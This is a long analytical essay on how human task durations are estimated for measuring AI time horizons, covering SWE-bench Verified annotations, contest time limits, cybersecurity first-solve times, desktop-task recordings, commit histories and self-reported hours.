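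In a March 2026 study using the same labels, METR estimated a horizon of 39 minutes for GPT-5, shorter than the 51 minutes Kwa and colleagues had found for o1, a considerably older model. The new study used different runs, covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and didn't weight them by repository. METR warns that the range of durations in SWE-bench Verified is too narrow for stable estimates. On METR's own tasks, GPT-5's horizon was more than three times as long.

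The study mainly aimed to compare the automatic tests with the judgment of the projects' maintainers. Four maintainers reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the tests and decided whether they would accept them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests, but about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers' decisions.

Both calculations used the same human durations, although the annotators had estimated only the time to work out a solution and write it. The maintainers also rejected code for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. When METR showed them the original human repairs without identifying them as such, they accepted only 68%. An engineer would often need more time than the label allows to satisfy them, so the 8-minute figure combines a strict standard for the AI system with a looser one for the imagined human.

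### Timing six of the tasks

Kwa and colleagues checked the labels by having contractors attempt six SWE-bench Verified tasks, which produced seven baselines. The four tasks from the lowest bucket took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one fell within the bucket's 15-minute limit. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, more than eight times METR's value for the bucket. The two tasks from the 1-to-4-hour bucket took between 2 and 3 hours, close to the assigned value of 2 hours.

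If 33 minutes were the right duration for the lowest bucket, the horizon in the invented example would double every 195 days instead of every 74. The error in the labels could therefore explain the whole difference between the two trends that Kwa and colleagues found.

But Brand and Denain point out that six tasks, about 1% of the benchmark, are too few for strong conclusions, and that METR doesn't specify how familiar the engineers were with the repositories. The four times from the lowest bucket also vary widely. If such times are log-normal, a 95% confidence interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. This rules out METR's 3.9 minutes for people like these contractors, but not the 8.7 minutes that a five-minute floor would give.

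The pattern makes sense if newcomers need a roughly fixed amount of time to find their way around the code. If this takes 25 minutes, a 4-minute repair takes 29 minutes, about seven times as long, while a 2-hour repair takes 2 hours 25 minutes, about a fifth longer. The annotators' estimates could therefore be right for the engineer they had to imagine but far too short for METR's contractors.

Timing people on the whole benchmark would settle much of this. With METR's values for the buckets, one successful attempt at each of the 500 tasks would take about 250 hours, or perhaps 350 hours if tasks in the lowest bucket really take 33 minutes each. Failed attempts would add to this. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the original annotation campaign took about 2,265 hours, so the timing would have been feasible by comparison. But OpenAI wanted to find out which tasks were fair, and the duration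 estimates were a by-product.

### Maintainers and newcomers on the same issues

METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors provides more direct evidence about familiarity, but the sample is very small. The experiment used six tasks from five issues in one of METR's internal repositories, as one issue contained two separate problems. METR has times from both a maintainer and a contractor for only four of the tasks.

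| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Difference (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 76 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 93 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 64 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 88 |

The contractor's solution to issue 8 scored only 0.25 out of 1, so it still needed changes before the maintainers could merge it. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task. Only two of the four pairs therefore compare acceptable solutions to exactly the same problem.

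A fixed delay fits the numbers better than the multiple that Kwa and colleagues report. Maintainers took 5 minutes on three of the four tasks, so only issue 8 can help distinguish between the two. On the other three tasks, contractors took about 16 times as long as maintainers, or 76 minutes longer. Issue 8 would therefore take a contractor more than five hours if the ratio held, or 96 minutes if the delay were fixed. The contractor spent 113 minutes on it but didn't finish the job properly.

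Kwa and colleagues' account of what slowed the contractors down is consistent with a fixed delay. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and had to find out what DVC was or remind themselves what bootstrapping meant. Once they had looked something up, they wouldn't need to do it again later in the task.

If the delay is fixed, no single multiplier can convert a maintainer's time into a newcomer's. Adding 76 minutes makes a 5-minute task about 16 times as long, but makes an eight-hour task only about 16% longer. AI progress would then look faster when measured with estimates for people who know the code than with newcomers' times, because the estimates are lower by a much larger proportion on easy tasks than on hard ones.

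This may not hold for long tasks. A large change may depend on design decisions throughout the project, and a newcomer could lose time at every step. METR's longest task took a maintainer 235 minutes, but no contractor's time is available for comparison.

OpenAI asked annotators how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase. On a project like django, those hours give the engineer a head start over a contractor who opens the code for the first time, but not a maintainer's knowledge. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless treat the SWE-bench labels as representing a maintainer's time. The labels also exclude the hours spent getting to know the codebase. If an engineer studies a project for three hours and then fixes a bug in ten minutes, the right label is "under 15 minutes", while timing the work from the start would give 3 hours 10 minutes.

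It isn't obvious which of these people an AI system should be compared with. On METR's internal issues, where the contractors' times were the better guide, the code was new to the systems. They had more knowledge of general tools and techniques than the contractors, but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. The simplest issue for maintainers, adding comments to ten Python files, took them less than five minutes, but none of about 30 AI runs completed it. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public and popular, so AI models have probably learned a good deal about them in training, and a newcomer's time may be the wrong comparison there.

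### Estimates by experts and task authors

GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench also use time estimates, but without OpenAI's panel of three annotators and four buckets. For GPQA Diamond's science questions, METR averages the times two experts reported. These times are in minutes, so nobody has to choose a minimum time for the shortest questions. They are more precise than buckets, but GPQA questions that take experts longer are only slightly harder for AI systems.

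In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the people who write the tasks also estimate how long they would take a human. Task writers know the intended solution and the traps, so they are at least as likely to underestimate the time as annotators who had read a gold patch. If only the task's writer gives an estimate, researchers also can't calculate agreement between estimators.

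### A benchmark near its ceiling

AI systems now solve almost all of SWE-bench Verified, so Vals AI stopped running it on new models. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second place, solved 97% of the tasks estimated to take a human under 15 minutes, 95% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and all of those above one hour. Its success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer and is never near 50%, so these results can't be used to estimate its 50% time horizon.

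The high scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. Some tests, for instance, required a particular function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't ask for. OpenAI considered the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve as written.

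The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the missing details, but more likely it had memorized many of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the original repairs or issue texts. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included information from Django's later release notes about a parameter that the tests required. When a model has memorized a repair, the time an engineer would need to work it out is no longer a good guide to how hard the task is for the model.

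OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The research group Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

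## Contest time limits, solve times and rules of thumb

Thousands of skilled people attempt the same contest problems against a clock, so researchers could learn how long the problems take, without paying anyone, if organizers published solve times. Organizers usually publish only a time limit for the whole set of problems, which they choose before the contest starts. The limit therefore differs from HCAST's baselines, which are measured working times, and from the labels in SWE-bench Verified, which are estimates for single problems. It also isn't the time a typical entrant takes to finish the set, because most entrants fail some of the problems.

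Researchers who want a duration for each problem have to divide up the contest's time limit and decide how to treat failures, as METR did for the AIME.

### Dividing up a three-hour exam

The AIME gives students 180 minutes for 15 questions. Thomas Kwa, who took the exam four times in high school, estimated for METR how much time a student should allot to each question. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and that the times are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

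Even spacing means that each question takes a fixed multiple of the time for the one before. There are 14 steps between 15 questions, so the multiple is the fourteenth root of 5, or about 1.12. If the first question takes *a* minutes, the whole exam takes

a × (1 + 5^(1/14) + 5^(2/14) + … + 5^(14/14)) ≈ 37.8a

Setting this equal to 180 gives about 4.8 minutes for the first question and 23.8 for the last. If the organizers allowed four hours for the same questions, every duration would be a third longer.

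METR then applied its success correction, assuming a student who scores about 10 and has a 98% chance of solving question 1 and a 10% chance of solving question 15. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the correction amounts to dividing each time by the success rate. Question 1 then takes 4.9 minutes and question 15 takes 238.

The table shows how the correction grows. The success rates for the first and last questions come from METR. The rates in between are illustrative and assume that the log-odds fall by equal steps, which gives an expected score of 9.3.

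| Question | Share of the 180 minutes | Success rate | Corrected duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 98% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 90% | 8.4 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 70% | 15 |
| 11 | 15.0 | 39% | 39 |
| 13 | 18.9 | 21% | 90 |
| 15 | 23.8 | 10% | 238 |

The corrected duration for the last question is almost an hour longer than the whole exam, and the corrected durations for all 15 questions add up to more than 11 hours.

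The arithmetic is right, but 238 minutes is the expected total when students try the question one after another, for 24 minutes each, until one succeeds. That takes ten students on average, and they could work side by side, so by METR's own definition this isn't a four-hour task. The figure also doesn't measure how long one student would need without a time limit. A student with a 10% chance of solving the question in 24 minutes might solve it in an hour, or might never solve it.

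The corrected duration also depends on how long failed attempts are assumed to last. A student who can't see how to begin question 15 may give up after a few minutes and go back to check earlier answers. If each of the nine expected failures lasted five minutes, the corrected duration would be 23.8 + 9 × 5, or about 69 minutes.

Leaving out the correction would also mislead. Question 15 would count as only five times as long as question 1, although nearly every student at this level solves question 1 and hardly any solve question 15. Much of the difficulty of a contest question is in finding the right idea, which some people do quickly and others never do. The correction converts that difficulty into minutes, so the result is closer to a difficulty score than to a working time.

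The correction also makes the durations depend heavily on the imagined student. METR puts a student who scores 10 among roughly the top 250 in the United States, and says it chose this level to be roughly consistent with the people on whom its other durations are based. Question 15 would have a duration of 26 minutes for a stronger student with a 90% chance of solving it, and almost 40 hours for a weaker student with a 1% chance. Question 1's duration would change far less, so the choice of student also changes how wide a range of durations the exam covers. The exam covers 2.3 doublings of human time before the correction and 5.6 after it, so more than half of the range comes from assumed success rates.

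The assumption that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest matters less. If the ratio were ten, the uncorrected times would run from 3.0 to 29.8 minutes.

METR's horizons on AIME questions, and the trend in them, depend on these choices. Without the correction, no question takes longer than 24 minutes, so any horizon above that would be an extrapolation. Suppose one model solves questions like number 5 half the time, and another, released a year later, does the same on questions like number 13. The horizon would then double about every nine months with the uncorrected times and about every three and a half months with the corrected ones. METR estimates a doubling time of about three months for the AIME.

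### One person's practice times

METR used a rule of thumb to estimate how long LiveCodeBench problems take. The benchmark consists mostly of problems from the programming sites LeetCode and AtCoder, sorted into easy, medium and hard. Kwa assigned these groups median times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes, roughly how long he remembered LeetCode problems taking him when he was preparing for job interviews. He then spread the times in each group evenly on a logarithmic scale from half the median to double it, so easy problems are assigned 4 to 16 minutes, medium ones 10 to 40, and hard ones 20 to 80.

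This spread allows for differences between problems in the same group, but not for errors in the medians. METR says it isn't particularly confident in the medians, and that they may be wrong if newer versions of the benchmark include more problems from Codeforces, a site whose problems are much harder.

The ratio of solve times between easy and hard problems matters more than the exact medians. The doubling time wouldn't change if Kwa was faster than a typical programmer by the same factor at every difficulty level, but it would be wrong if he was unusually fast only on easy problems.

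METR found that AI success falls much more steeply with human time on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. For the slopes to match, hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times. If an easy problem takes 8 minutes, a hard one would then take more than five hours. METR considers a ratio that large unlikely and suspects instead that hard problems are harder in ways that solve time doesn't measure.

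METR adjusted AIME times for success rate, multiplying the hardest question's time by ten, but made no such adjustment for LiveCodeBench, which also uses contest-style problems. If Kwa solved only half of the hard LiveCodeBench problems he tried, the AIME method would raise their median time from 40 to about 80 minutes.

METR used measured times for MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Kwa built a small app and timed himself, without a calculator, until he had at least four questions at each level. He got 24 of 28 right. METR modeled the times at each level as log-normal and lengthened them according to his success rate at that level. With so few attempts, a single mistake can change the estimates a good deal. If he got three out of four right at some level, the correction made every duration at that level a third longer.

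More attempts by Kwa would reduce that noise, but the times would still come from one person, who has taken the exams for the American mathematical olympiads three times. People's times on the same task commonly differ by a factor of about two, so the choice of person alone could make METR's MATH horizons wrong by that much.

### The first team to finish

Some contests record solve times as well as a time limit. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for weaknesses in systems that the organizers have prepared, and prove they succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. The organizers can log when each team submits each flag, which gives a separate time for each problem.

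*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes 40 problems from four such contests and labels each with its first solve time, the time the first team needed to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

The labels are useful for ranking the problems by difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, most attempts at problems with first solve times of up to 11 minutes succeeded, and no model solved a problem with a longer time without hints. Models have since moved far beyond that point. Peters (2025) notes in *Extending cyber task horizons* that by November 2025 Anthropic was reporting a success rate of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's selection of Cybench problems.

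But a first solve time is the fastest team's time, whereas METR's durations are averages over the baseliners who succeeded. The difference can be large when many teams compete. Suppose teams' times on a problem are log-normal and vary by a factor of 2.3, like those of METR's baseliners, and a typical team needs an hour. The fastest of 10 teams would then take about 17 minutes, the fastest of 100 about 7, and the fastest of 1,000 about 4.

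The example shows that a first solve time depends on how many people enter. It leaves out some features of real contests, where many teams never try a given problem and nobody can solve one faster than they can read it. Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for the HackTheBox contest, the source of 17 of their problems, and just over 500 for HKCert, the source of two. Under the example's assumptions, the same problem would have a first solve time about 40% shorter at HackTheBox than at HKCert.

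Other errors can make the times too long. A contest clock keeps running while a team sleeps or works on a different problem, so the first solve time of almost 25 hours may include much less than 25 hours of work. The times can also be too short, because several members of a team may work on a problem together. If four people work together for two hours, the clock records two hours for eight hours of labor.

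Reported solve times can be much longer than the time people spent working on a task. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of security exercises, reports average human solve times of more than 2,000 hours for two of its challenges, which would be about a year of full-time work on each. Another challenge took people 41.6 hours on average, although 82% of them solved it and AI models needed about a minute. The most likely explanation is that these figures measure how long people left a challenge unsolved, including time they spent on other things.

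Most people are also much less skilled than the winning teams. In a study described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, novices and technical users, some with a background in security, had eight hours and the best chatbots available in August 2025. They still found the harder capture-the-flag problems very difficult. A first solve time for problems like these is a poor guide to how long such people would take, or whether they would finish.

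Complete contest logs would be much more useful than first solve times alone. With hundreds of teams on the same problem, researchers could calculate a median solve time and measure the success rate, which METR had to assume for the AIME. Competitors also have a strong incentive to work quickly, which METR tries to create by paying bonuses. Peters (2025) tried to collect such logs for *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, but most of the old contest sites had disappeared or were inaccessible, and the makers of the datasets didn't reply to his requests.

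Even complete logs wouldn't show which problem a team was working on at a given moment. They would also come from people who practice for this kind of contest and are working on self-contained problems that the organizers expect someone to solve before the contest ends. A security professional examining an unfamiliar company's systems has neither advantage.

### Time horizons for cybersecurity

Peters tested whether METR's trend also held for offensive cybersecurity, using 552 tasks from five collections that ranged from one-second terminal commands to the longest Cybench problem. In July 2025, he reported that the best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. METR's horizon for software tasks was about ten times as long.

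Cybench was the only one of the five with recorded human times for its problems. For the shortest tasks, Peters timed himself on a sample and estimated the rest. He also estimated durations for 150 problems from two other capture-the-flag collections, with help from Claude Opus 4 and using Cybench problems as reference points. The speed of the fastest teams therefore influenced his estimates for problems for which he had no first solve times. Peters, a software engineer, writes that he relied more on the model as the problems got longer and more complex.

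A LessWrong commenter pointed out that first solve times represent the fastest competitors rather than typical experts, and Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's. To explain all of it, first solve times would have to be about a tenth of typical times, which happens in the invented example above once about 200 teams compete. Peters also suggests that the tasks may be harder for AI systems, since they offer little feedback and one wrong step can ruin an attempt.

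If the contest times are too short and the times for terminal commands are about right, the error also makes progress from short tasks to long ones look slower than it was, because it compresses the upper part of the scale.

Peters and Jack Payne then extended the study. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, they planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile these with first solve times where available. The work grew into a larger human study, which involved ten security professionals according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. He also says that his grants led to the creation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Miller's conference talk about his work with Peters and Payne, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026), describes human participants and AI models attempting tasks of increasing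 length.

The Lyptus study covers seven benchmarks, including Cybench. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the study added a dataset of 291 tasks whose time estimates the ten professionals calibrated. The study found 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024.

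The new durations for Cybench range from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study. The shortest is almost 19 times as long as the shortest first solve time, while the longest is about a quarter of the longest first solve time. Replacing the fastest team with a typical expert would explain why the shortest time rose, but not why the longest fell. Either the longest first solve times included many hours when nobody was working, or the professionals underestimated the hardest problems, or the study left some of those problems out.

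These changes make it difficult to compare the 2025 and 2026 horizons. The horizon rose from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours, a factor of 32, or five doublings, between models released about ten months apart. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, it should have grown only about 3.4 times, to around 20 minutes. The remaining factor of nine must come largely from differences in method, including the human durations, the choice of tasks and how much work the models could do.

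The last of these, the limit on how much a model can do, has a large effect on its own. Peters stopped each model after 15 or 25 tool calls on the capture-the-flag problems. Lyptus allowed two million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Raising that limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The human durations were the same under both token limits.

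*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses experts' measured times for over a third of its tasks and expert estimates for the rest, rather than contest times. AISI puts both kinds on one scale and warns that the estimates could be too high or too low. Its error bars come from resampling tasks and AI runs, so they don't include the uncertainty in the human times, and neither do METR's.

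AISI focuses on an 80% success rate, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. If success falls with task length at the same rate as on METR's tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes. Peters had found 6 minutes for the best models released a few months earlier.

| Study | Human durations | Reported horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | First solve times for Cybench, estimates for most other tasks | 6 minutes at 50% success, best models | About 5 months |
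| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.2 hours at 50% success, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Measured times for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The doubling times are much closer together than the horizons. We would expect this if the studies' durations differed mainly by a constant factor, but the new Cybench range suggests that they don't. Some of the agreement may be luck. AISI itself had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025.

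Models also reach the limit of expert-timed tasks sooner than that of contest problems. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and few of those six have measured times. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, AISI found that success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

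## Durations taken from recordings, activity logs and commit history

A contest log shows when a team submitted an answer, but not how long the team worked on it. Other records of human work have the same problem to different degrees. A screen recording covers every second of an attempt. An edit log may have an entry every few minutes, and a commit history, the record of saved changes to a project's code, may have one entry a day or fewer. The longer the gaps, the more researchers have to guess about what the person was doing.

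### Recordings of desktop and web tasks

METR took some of its human times from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks such as extracting the subtitles from a video. *OSWorld* (2024) describes timing computer science students on their first attempts at the tasks. The students had basic computer skills but, like METR's contractors, were new to the tasks. They hadn't seen the software before either, so their times include looking for the right menu. Their median time was 112 seconds, and a significant number of tasks took 900 seconds or more. METR calls these times "demo lengths", although that term suggests somebody showing how to do a familiar task.

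METR's success correction uses the students' overall success rate of 72.36%. Their success rate was sharply lower on longer tasks, so a single correction is too large for short tasks and too small for long ones.

| Human time | Students' success rate | Multiplier at that rate | METR's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 84.91% | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 81.08% | 1.23 | 1.38 |
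| Over 3 minutes | 49.57% | 2.02 | 1.38 |

Separate multipliers would make the long tasks 71% longer relative to the short ones, which is about three quarters of a doubling. METR's single multiplier therefore makes progress from short tasks to long ones look somewhat slower.

OSWorld also includes 30 impossible tasks, some of which ask for a feature the software no longer has. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. The human duration of such a task is how long a person looks before concluding this, so it depends on their patience as well as on the task.

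WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, including an online shop and a site for sharing code. METR took its human times for WebArena from published step-by-step records of attempts. For *WebArena* (2023), five graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates, taking 110 seconds on average and succeeding 78% of the time. The benchmark has 812 tasks, so only about a fifth of them were timed. Tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in length. One template produces both a request to copy a single code project and a request to copy all of Facebook's projects.

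OSWorld later reported a median of 35 seconds and a success rate of 88% for students on 100 WebArena tasks. This may not conflict with the earlier average of 110 seconds, because a few long tasks raise an average much more than a median. If the times are log-normal, a geometric standard deviation of 4.5 across tasks would explain the whole difference. In that case, using 110 seconds as the length of a typical WebArena task would overstate it by a factor of three.

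As on HCAST's short tasks, the measured time depends on whether it includes reading the instructions. Fifteen seconds of reading and planning would add 13% to a 112-second task and 42% to a 35-second one. The length of a demonstration leaves out even more, because the person has already worked out what to do. For RLBench, a robotics benchmark, METR assumed that the human time equals the length of the demonstrations supplied with the tasks.

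### Edit events in Google Drive

The KNOWS researchers calculated working hours from Google Drive edit events. They treated any gap of more than an hour as the end of a session, then added up the lengths of the main annotator's sessions. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* gives these times for one version of each of the benchmark's 22 original tasks.

Suppose somebody edits a document from 9:00 to 9:40, from 10:30 to 11:00, and from 14:00 to 14:30. The 50-minute gap counts as work and the three-hour gap doesn't, so the total is two and a half hours. The total is right if the person spent the 50 minutes searching the web for material, which KNOWS tasks require, but too long if they were taking a break. It also leaves out any searching they did before the first edit.

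The measured human time may also include edits that weren't part of the task, because the researchers used the same documents to debug the programs that score AI systems. It may be too short for people who helped design the benchmark, since they probably needed less time to understand what a task required.

The times range from 24 minutes to 18.8 hours, with a median of 2.3 hours and a mean of 3.8 hours. The paper's estimate of about three hours per task lies between the median and the mean. The two longest tasks, a reference list for a university course and a product comparison, account for 39% of the total time. Without them, the mean would be 2.6 hours. The edit times alone can't show whether these two tasks were unusually long or took unusually long to debug.

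### What commits and pull requests record

Software developers usually keep their code in a version control system such as Git. They save each finished piece of work as a commit, a set of changes with a description and a date. *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software* (Robles, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the author, who wrote the changes, from the committer, who added them to the project. Git stores a separate date for each, and the author's date is usually the better guide to when the work happened.

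As Robles and colleagues point out, both dates show when somebody performed an action, not how long the work behind it took. A commit at 15:00 could follow five minutes of work or a whole day.

A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the main version of a project. The developer normally prepares the commits on a branch, a separate copy of the code's history, and other people review them before somebody merges the branch. Sites such as GitHub record when the developer opened the pull request and when somebody merged it.

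The time between these two events is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of work. It starts after the developer has written much or all of the code, and it includes any days spent waiting for a reviewer. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) notes that after approval, developers may still spend considerable time applying the reviewers' comments, resolving conflicts with other people's changes and investigating failed tests.

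### One change with three durations

Researchers need a rule for calculating a duration from commit dates. Suppose a developer fixes a bug with six commits. Three are on a Monday, at 13:00, 13:30 and 14:00, and three are on the Wednesday of the following week, at 12:00, 12:40 and 13:00.

| Rule | Calculation | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the gaps between commits, ignoring any longer than 3 hours | 1 hour on Monday and 1 hour on Wednesday | 2 hours |
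| Count the days with at least one commit | Monday and Wednesday | 2 days |
| Measure the span from the first commit to the last | Monday 13:00 to Wednesday 13:00 | 9 days |

The same developer's work on the same bug can be measured as two hours, two eight-hour working days (16 hours) or nine calendar days (216 hours). Sixteen hours is three doublings more than two hours, and 216 hours is almost seven doublings more. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, the difference between two hours and 216 hours corresponds to nearly four years of AI progress.

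All of these durations may be wrong. If the developer spent Monday morning looking for the bug, adding up the gaps between commits misses that work, because it came before the first commit. Researchers could add two hours for the start of each session, which would raise the total from two hours to six, but four of those hours would be assumed. Counting active days treats an hour of work as a full day, and the nine-day span includes a week in which the developer may have worked on something else.

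Adding up the gaps between commits works worst for small changes. A change with one commit has no gaps, so its measured duration is zero, which can't be placed on the logarithmic scale used for time horizons. Researchers would have to choose a minimum duration, as Kwa and colleagues did for the lowest bucket of SWE-bench Verified.

The cutoff also affects estimates from real data. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) presents a simulated games console for research on explainable AI and uses the gap rule to estimate the effort behind it. With a three-hour cutoff, the project's 373 commits over 29 days form 52 sessions totalling 137 hours. The total is 106 hours with a two-hour cutoff and 162 hours with a four-hour one, which is 53% more, although the paper describes the division into sessions as insensitive to the exact cutoff. Raising the cutoff from three hours to four adds 25 hours, which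 must come from only seven or eight of the 372 gaps between commits.

*The standard coder* (2019) replaces the fixed cutoff with a statistical model of each developer's habits. If somebody usually commits between 9:00 and 18:00, a 17-hour gap from 17:00 to 10:00 the next morning probably contains at most two hours of coding. The model uses such patterns to estimate how likely the developer was to be coding at different times within a gap. This should remove many nights and weekends, but it can't identify an afternoon of meetings. Regular office hours are also a risky assumption for open-source software. Robles and colleagues describe an earlier study of the Linux kernel that found constant effort throughout the week.

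### Checking the estimates with developers

The best test of these rules would be to have developers log their hours on each change and compare the logs with the durations calculated from their commits. Robles and colleagues used a less direct method, asking contributors to six large open-source projects whether they worked on the project full-time. They received more than 1,000 answers and, for each project, found the number of commits in six months that best separated the full-time developers from the rest.

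This is useful for estimating a whole project's effort in person-months. But it compares commits with developers' descriptions of their own jobs over half a year, so it can't show whether a particular commit took 20 minutes or two days. Even this much checking is unusual. In Robles and colleagues' table comparing their method with earlier ones, only theirs is marked as validated with developers.

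Companies can use more detailed records. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) relies on a measure of the time spent on each code change that draws on the company's existing tools. Such tools should be more accurate than commit dates, but they can still miss work such as reading documentation or querying a database while forming an idea, which are examples from *Understanding What Software Engineers Are Working on* (2020). Some of this happens before the developer has created any record of the change, so it is hard to know later which change it belonged to. Outsiders rarely have access to these logs, and most coding benchmarks use open-source projects, for which comparable logs rarely exist.

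### Spreading hours over days in the Codex repository

In a study of the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI had language models estimate how many hours each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken an engineer without AI. Epoch used commit dates only to assign those hours to days.

Epoch wanted to know how often a developer produced more in a day than anybody could without AI. For each pull request, it looked up the commits on the branch and counted each date on which a person had committed something as one contributor-day for that person. It divided the pull request's estimated hours evenly among these contributor-days, then added up each person's hours for each day.

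Among 41 core contributors, the share of contributor-days with at least 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% (only two of 101) in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share was about 1% for the rest of 2025, so nearly all of the increase came in 2026, when the counts were much larger.

Epoch says it has no ground truth for checking how it assigned hours to days. Suppose a developer works from Monday to Wednesday on a pull request that the models estimate at 30 hours. If the developer commits every day, each day gets 10 hours. If the developer commits only on Wednesday, that day gets all 30 hours and counts as more than anybody could do alone. The share of such days could therefore change when developers commit more or less often, even if they produce the same amount of code.

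### Calendar time in SWE-CI

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses commit history to choose tasks but doesn't measure how long people worked on them. An AI system starts with an old version of a project and has to develop it until it passes the tests of a later version. Across the 100 tasks, the two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

These figures describe how much of the project's history a task covers. Chen and colleagues chose the start and end points by looking for periods in which the project's dependencies (the other software it needs) stayed the same. A task therefore ends where somebody changed a dependency, possibly in the middle of a piece of work. They then ranked the remaining 137 candidates by time span and number of commits and kept the top 100. This favored long histories, including those of projects that developed slowly.

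Converting the 233 days into working time requires assuming how many people worked on the project and how many hours they worked. One person working full-time would work about 1,280 hours, using Kwa and colleagues' 167-hour month. If each of the 71 commits took two hours, the total would be 142 hours. These estimates differ by a factor of nine, or more than three doublings. An AI system might also need less work than the original developers, because it only has to pass the final tests and doesn't have to repeat their abandoned ideas.

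### Hours reported by the people who did the work

People who report their own hours can exclude nights, meetings and other projects from the total. METR's *Research Update* gives times for 18 real issues that maintainers resolved during METR's trial of how AI affects experienced developers' productivity. Fifteen came from the open-source project stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The issues took between 20 minutes and four hours and averaged 1.3 hours. METR chose issues for which the original developers had written tests, starting with the shortest, so longer work is probably underrepresented.

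The maintainers did more than write code that passes tests. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues, it passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, but none of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing documentation and too few new tests. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed. That is a third of the maintainers' average time of 1.3 hours, so using their full time as the duration of a task that only requires passing the tests probably overstates how long the task takes.

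Familiarity with the repository matters here too, but the sample is too small to measure its effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 59 minutes on METR's own tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 44% on a task of 1.3 hours. If newcomers needed 76 minutes more than maintainers, as in METR's small comparison on its internal repository, the prediction would be 30%. The measured success rate was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 57%, which includes both predictions.

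Self-reported hours are also available for work outside software. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The professionals reported how long each task takes in real work, and others in the same occupation checked the times and corrected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the reported times may still be too high or too low. The paper also gives two inconsistent averages for the 220 public tasks, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in the cost analysis and 9.49 hours in the table of task statistics.

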